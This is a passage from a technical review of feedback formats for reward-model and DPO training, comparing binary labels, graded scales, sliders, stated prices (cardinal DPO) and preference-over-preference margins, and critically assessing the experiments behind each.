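Developers could instead spend the money on a second annotator. Two binary labels on an evenly matched pair give 0.5 units of information, more than a single grade can give on any scale. At Δ = 2, two binary labels are about as informative as one four-level label. The second annotator has to read everything again, which takes far longer than a few seconds, but the second label also shows whether people disagree.

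A reward model has to score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled, so the number of prompts in its training data matters as well as the information in each comparison. A dataset with 7% fewer comparisons has up to 7% fewer prompts. That loss is probably small next to a 16% gain in information, but it would matter more for a rare subject with only a few dozen examples.

Developers can merge grades after collection but can't split them. Anyone with six-level data can combine "better" and "much better", retrain, and see whether accuracy on held-out pairs falls. If it doesn't, the distinction didn't improve that reward model's accuracy. Merging can't show how the same annotators would have behaved with fewer levels, or how much time they would have saved. To find that out, developers would have to randomly assign annotators to scales with two, four, six and eight levels, give every group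 the same pairs, and time them.

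## Strength as a measured amount: integer scores, sliders and willingness to pay

With a graded scale, developers have to choose a number for each grade, however many grades there are. They can instead ask annotators for a number directly, as a score, a slider position or a sum of money, and train the reward difference Δ to equal it.

### Fitting the difference

Write w for the amount by which the annotator says A is better than B, negative if B is better. Regression on differences minimises the squared error

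$$L=(\Delta-w)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta}=2(\Delta-w).$$

If the annotator says that email A is better by 3, training widens the gap Δ when it is below 3 and narrows it when it is above 3. Each pair therefore has a finite target, even with a single label.

When annotators disagree, the best Δ is the average of their amounts. If 80% say that A is better by 1 and 20% say that B is better by 1, the average is 0.6. If both groups say 3 instead of 1, it is 1.8. With the binary loss, Δ would be 1.39 in both cases, because only the share of votes matters. With measured amounts, Δ is in the annotators' units, so β has to suit them.

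The push grows with the size of the error and has no upper limit, so a single mistaken entry can badly distort training. If nine annotators enter 3 and the tenth types 300 by accident, the average used as the target rises from 3 to 32.7.

Whitfill and Slocum use the same loss in DPO, with Δ defined as in DPO, and call the result cardinal DPO. With β = 0.1, the training target for an amount of 3 is an increase of 30 in the log-probability of response A relative to B.

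### Integer scores

The simplest way to measure strength is to number the grades from −3 to 3. Regression on these numbers then treats "much better" as a preference exactly three times as strong as "slightly better", because it assumes that the grades are equally spaced, as Scheffé did in 1952. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this assumption by learning the thresholds between grades.

The ends of the scale can also distort the fitted scores. Suppose the scale stops at 3, A is better than B by 3, and B is better than C by 1. A is then better than C by 4, but the annotator can only enter 3. Minimising the squared error over the three pairs puts A ahead of B by 2.67 and B ahead of C by 0.67, so the first gap is four times the second instead of three times, although the annotator graded both of those pairs correctly. Developers could reduce this distortion by reading the top grade as "at least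 3" and penalising only values of Δ below 3.

### Sliders

A slider replaces the list of grades with a nearly continuous range. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) used one in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* to teach robots what people want. A person watches two possible paths for the robot and sets the slider between −1 (a strong preference for one path) and 1 (a strong preference for the other). The middle means no preference.

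Their model of the person is

$$\psi=\frac{r_P-r_Q}{\alpha\,\delta},\quad\text{limited to the range from }-1\text{ to }1,$$

where ψ is the slider position, r_P and r_Q are the rewards of the two paths, and δ is the largest reward difference between any two paths. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how soon the person reaches the end of the slider. For a difference of 0.2δ, someone with α = 1 moves the slider to 0.2, and someone with α = 0.25 moves it to 0.8. The method estimates α for each person along with the rewards, so it can correct for people who use the slider more or less boldly. It also treats an answer at either end as a lower limit on the difference.

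Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with three options (one path, the other, or "about equal") in a driving simulation. The reward was a weighted sum of ten features of the path. When an algorithm chose the most informative questions, the similarity between the learned and true weights after 20 questions (1 is perfect) was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with three options. With random questions, it was 0.75 and 0.64. The slider improved the robot's behaviour less. With the algorithm's questions, the robot's path earned 97% of the best possible reward with three options and 100% with the slider.

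They then tested the slider on 18 people in one study and 14 in another, who taught a robot to serve a drink. Training on slider answers predicted each person's later slider answers significantly better. But people were not significantly happier with the path the robot chose, and they found three options slightly easier to use than the slider and about as expressive.

The slider had 21 positions, but people's answers were too noisy for such fine distinctions to be meaningful. The researchers used pilot trials to set the standard deviation of the noise at 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the main simulation. With that much noise, someone whose true position is 0.3 would land between −0.05 and 0.65 only about two thirds of the time. The researchers suggest the high value may mean their model of the person is inaccurate.

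Noisy slider positions can still be useful when averaged. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models, ranked them, and rated each conversation on a slider from 0 to 100. The ratings put a model tuned to each individual 1.46 points above one tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, a small but significant difference that the rankings did not detect. Yet people gave their highest rating to the model they had ranked first in only 68.8% of cases. The extra precision came from averaging about 2,000 sets of ratings, and a reward model would need similar averaging across pairs.

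### What order alone cannot show

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need to know how much better one response is than another. They prove that no algorithm that sees only which response won can always find the best available model, however many comparisons it has. The best model is the one whose responses have the highest total value to a single developer across all prompts.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose training can produce two models that differ only in their responses to those prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and model 2 writes the better email to Dana. The table shows what each improvement is worth to two developers.

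| | Better dose answer (model 1) | Better email (model 2) | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer X | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Developer Y | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

X and Y agree about which response is better on every prompt, so they produce identical binary labels. An algorithm given the same labels must return the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons can't help, because X and Y agree on those too.

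The result depends on there being only two models to choose from. If training could produce a third model with both the better dose answer and the better email, X and Y would both choose it. The theorem also doesn't show how often order-only training fails, because one possible failure is enough to prove it.

Its labels are also free of noise. If annotators made random errors of the same size on every prompt, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, repeated labels would reveal the amounts. X's annotators would choose the better dose answer more consistently than the better email, and Y's would do the reverse. Whitfill and Slocum therefore need their separate argument that the share of votes is a poor guide to importance. For example, annotators might agree as often in rejecting a spelling error as in rejecting dangerous medical advice, though the medical advice matters more.

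*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) addresses a related question about users who want different things. It assumes each user's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, and it divides the average value users could get from the best policy by the average value they get from the trained one. A ratio of 2 would mean the trained policy delivers half the possible value.

### Whether grades are enough

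The theorem covers binary labels, and the two-prompt proof can fail when labels are graded. X would call the dose answer "much better" and the email "slightly better", and Y would do the opposite, so an algorithm could tell X from Y by their grades.

This works only if a grade means the same thing on every prompt. If annotators judge each pair by the standards of its own task, "much better" for an email may be worth far less than "slightly better" for a drug dose. X and Y might then give identical grades, and the proof would apply again. It would also apply if both called each improvement "much better", even though X valued the two improvements at 100 and 10 and Y valued them at 10 and 100.

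In a case from Whitfill and Slocum, a top grade hides the size of an improvement. Model A corrects a dangerous medical answer, worth 100. Model B makes two small improvements in wording, worth 0.2 each. The table adds grades of 3 and 1.

| | Medical correction (A) | First wording change (B) | Second wording change (B) | A's total minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 99.6 |
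| Binary labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Grades | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the grades selects the right model, unlike counting wins. But the grades make A's contribution 1.5 times B's, when it is really 250 times as large. With three wording changes, the two models' totals would be tied. With 4 to 499, B would have the higher total, although A would still be worth more.

Raising the number for "much better" to 500 would fix this case, but every other pair with the same grade, such as one with a clearly better recipe, would then also count as much as 500 wording changes. A slider that ends at "strong preference" has the same limit, which an open-ended amount would avoid if annotators can give one sensibly.

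### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum asked for willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. Money has equal steps and a true zero. The researchers prove that regression followed by ordinary reward maximisation always finds the best available model if payments are accurate, cover every prompt and pair of responses, and are proportional to value.

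Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. They reported that naming a price added roughly 6% to 10% to the time for each comparison. In one example with a high price, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low price, 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately.

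Only one labeler priced each training pair. On a small separate set of pairs, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum suggest putting the prices on a common scale by dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation. As with grades, this works only if the labelers saw similar pairs. The dataset also mixes two methods, because some labelers, instead of giving prices, gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

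Nobody actually paid, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments are usually fairly similar. If people exaggerated every price by the same factor, the same model would still come out best. Exaggeration would matter if it were greater for some improvements than others, for example if people felt they ought to name a high price for safety.

It is also unclear whose money the price represents. A labeler who doesn't take the drug has little reason to pay for the right dose, so they have to imagine being someone who does. And the theorem concerns the developer's values, which may differ from those of a patient or a freelancer.

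Kirk and colleagues provide some independent evidence that people can name sensible prices. Participants stated the most they would pay, from $0 to $10, for a weekly subscription to each model, again without actually paying. The table compares the ratings and bids with those for an untuned model.

| Model | Difference in rating | Difference in weekly bid |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
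| Tuned on pooled preferences | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Prompted with facts about the user | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Each rating point corresponds to between 6 and 8 cents, so the two measures roughly match in the sizes of the differences as well as their order. In 72.3% of individual sets of conversations, participants gave the highest rating and the highest bid to the same model. But they bid just after rating, so their ratings may have influenced their bids. People may also find it easier to put a price on a whole assistant than on one corrected sentence.

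### Experiments with payments

Whitfill and Slocum first tested whether prices predict which model a labeler prefers. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could compare the models directly. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeler was indifferent.

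If each model gives one fixed response per prompt, ordinary DPO favours the model that wins more of the three prompts, and cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total price. The result therefore means that total prices predict the overall choice better than win counts do, which is the paper's central claim. But a labeler who has just priced three improvements may choose overall by simply adding up the prices. The researchers also tried several versions of the experiment in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising, so the advantage of total prices may be overstated.

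The second experiment used simulated preferences on a large set of response pairs. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between a reward model's scores, while ordinary DPO received only the sign. Cardinal DPO's responses ended up with a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if developers could afford only a tenth as many of them as of ordinary comparisons. The experiment doesn't show this for prices stated by people, because the simulated amounts had no errors and the same reward model both supplied them and judged the results.

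The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real prices. The first five rows of the table show how often each method favoured the better response in held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
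| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. Training on prices barely changed how many pairs the model got right overall, but it did better on the expensive pairs and worse on differences of style. The absolute figures are still poor. On differences of substance, both methods got fewer than half the pairs right, which is worse than a coin toss. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so its win rates amount to roughly 19 and 30 wins, a gap that could be due to chance.

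The results also vary widely with β. At β = 0.01, the methods got 50.0% and 65.0% of pairs right, and at β = 0.25 both got 34.0%. Whitfill and Slocum consider cardinal DPO robust because it was never worse. But a model that gets 34% of pairs right systematically chooses the worse response. This suggests a problem with the training or the test, so a lead of a few points is hard to interpret.

They also report that cardinal DPO's reward differences had a 55.9% smaller squared error than ordinary DPO's when predicting held-out prices. Unlike ordinary DPO, cardinal DPO is trained to minimise this error. If the true prices are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 have the right proportions but an average squared error of 4.67. Predicting 2 for every pair gives no information about relative strength, yet the error is only 0.67. A correlation between predictions and prices would have been a fairer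 measure.

None of the three experiments compares prices with ordinary grades. The first could easily have tested whether adding up 3s, 2s and 1s also predicted 90% of the labelers' choices. If so, developers could have kept the simpler scale.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators may find it easier to compare the strength of two preferences than to put a number on either. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two pairs of responses and asking which preference is stronger. The paper traces the idea to MACBETH, a method from decision analysis that builds a numerical scale from judgements about differences.

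If the preference in pair s is stronger than the one in pair w, they use the weaker pair's reward difference as a margin for the stronger:

$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta_s-m),\qquad m=\Delta_w\ \text{limited to the range from 0 to 10}.$$

Suppose the medical correction has Δ = 1. If the wording change has Δ = 2, the push on the medical pair is 0.73, compared with 0.27 under the binary loss. If the wording change has Δ = 0.2, the push is 0.31. Training treats m as a fixed number because it could otherwise lower the loss by reducing the weaker pair's Δ until the wrong response scored higher. To keep m stable, the method computes it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

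The impossibility theorem can still apply to these answers. One annotator might value a medical correction at 100 and two wording changes at 0.2 each, while another values the correction at 0.3 and the wording changes at 0.2 each. Both would rank the three improvements in the same order, but the first should prefer model A and the second model B. Developers could tell the two annotators apart with a series of medical answers, each better than the last by about as much as one wording change. Counting the steps would measure the whole correction, but the first annotator would need 500 of them.

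Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, using its ratings to decide which preference was stronger. They chose the comparisons in two ways. One made every pair the stronger member equally often. The other drew two pairs at random, so pairs with strong preferences were the stronger member more often. The table shows averages, in per cent, over six runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The last two columns give the win rate against ordinary DPO, as judged by the reward model UltraRM, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

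| Training | Held-out pairs | RewardBench | Against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | – | 11.7 |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Difference in ratings as margin | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Difference in ratings as weight | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Stronger preference, each pair equally often | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
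| Stronger preference, random pairs | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

Random comparisons produced the best text, slightly ahead of margins taken directly from the ratings. Using each pair equally often gave much better accuracy on held-out pairs but worse text. Chittepu and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on weak preferences and lowered it on strong ones.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini answer the question for 5,000 preferences. The model trained on its answers beat ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the model trained with margins from the ratings. On AlpacaEval, the model's 0.7-point lead was within the error ranges.

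Some of the benefit may come from longer training. The method used two comparisons for every original pair, doubling the number of training examples. The other methods still performed worse after a second pass through the full dataset. But in a test with only 7,500 pairs, one comparison per pair gave a win rate of 57%, below the 60% for margins from the ratings. The win rate reached 77% with four comparisons per pair, but the other methods were not given a matching amount of extra training.

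Chittepu and colleagues also tested the method with noisy answers. They made errors more likely when two preferences were similar in strength, and increased the noise in steps. When the two rating differences were 2 points apart, an answer was right 88% of the time at the lowest noise level and only 53% at the highest. Yet with random comparisons, the win rate rose from 56% to 59%. They describe the method as robust, but the result could also mean that much of the gain doesn't depend on knowing which preference is stronger. In another test, which reversed answers regardless of how similar the preferences were, the win rate did fall as the noise increased.

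No person answered the question in any of these experiments. To answer it from scratch, an annotator would have to read two prompts and four responses, twice as much as for a graded comparison. An annotator who had just compared both pairs could answer with little extra reading, but would still have to weigh unrelated subjects against each other, such as a drug dose and an email.
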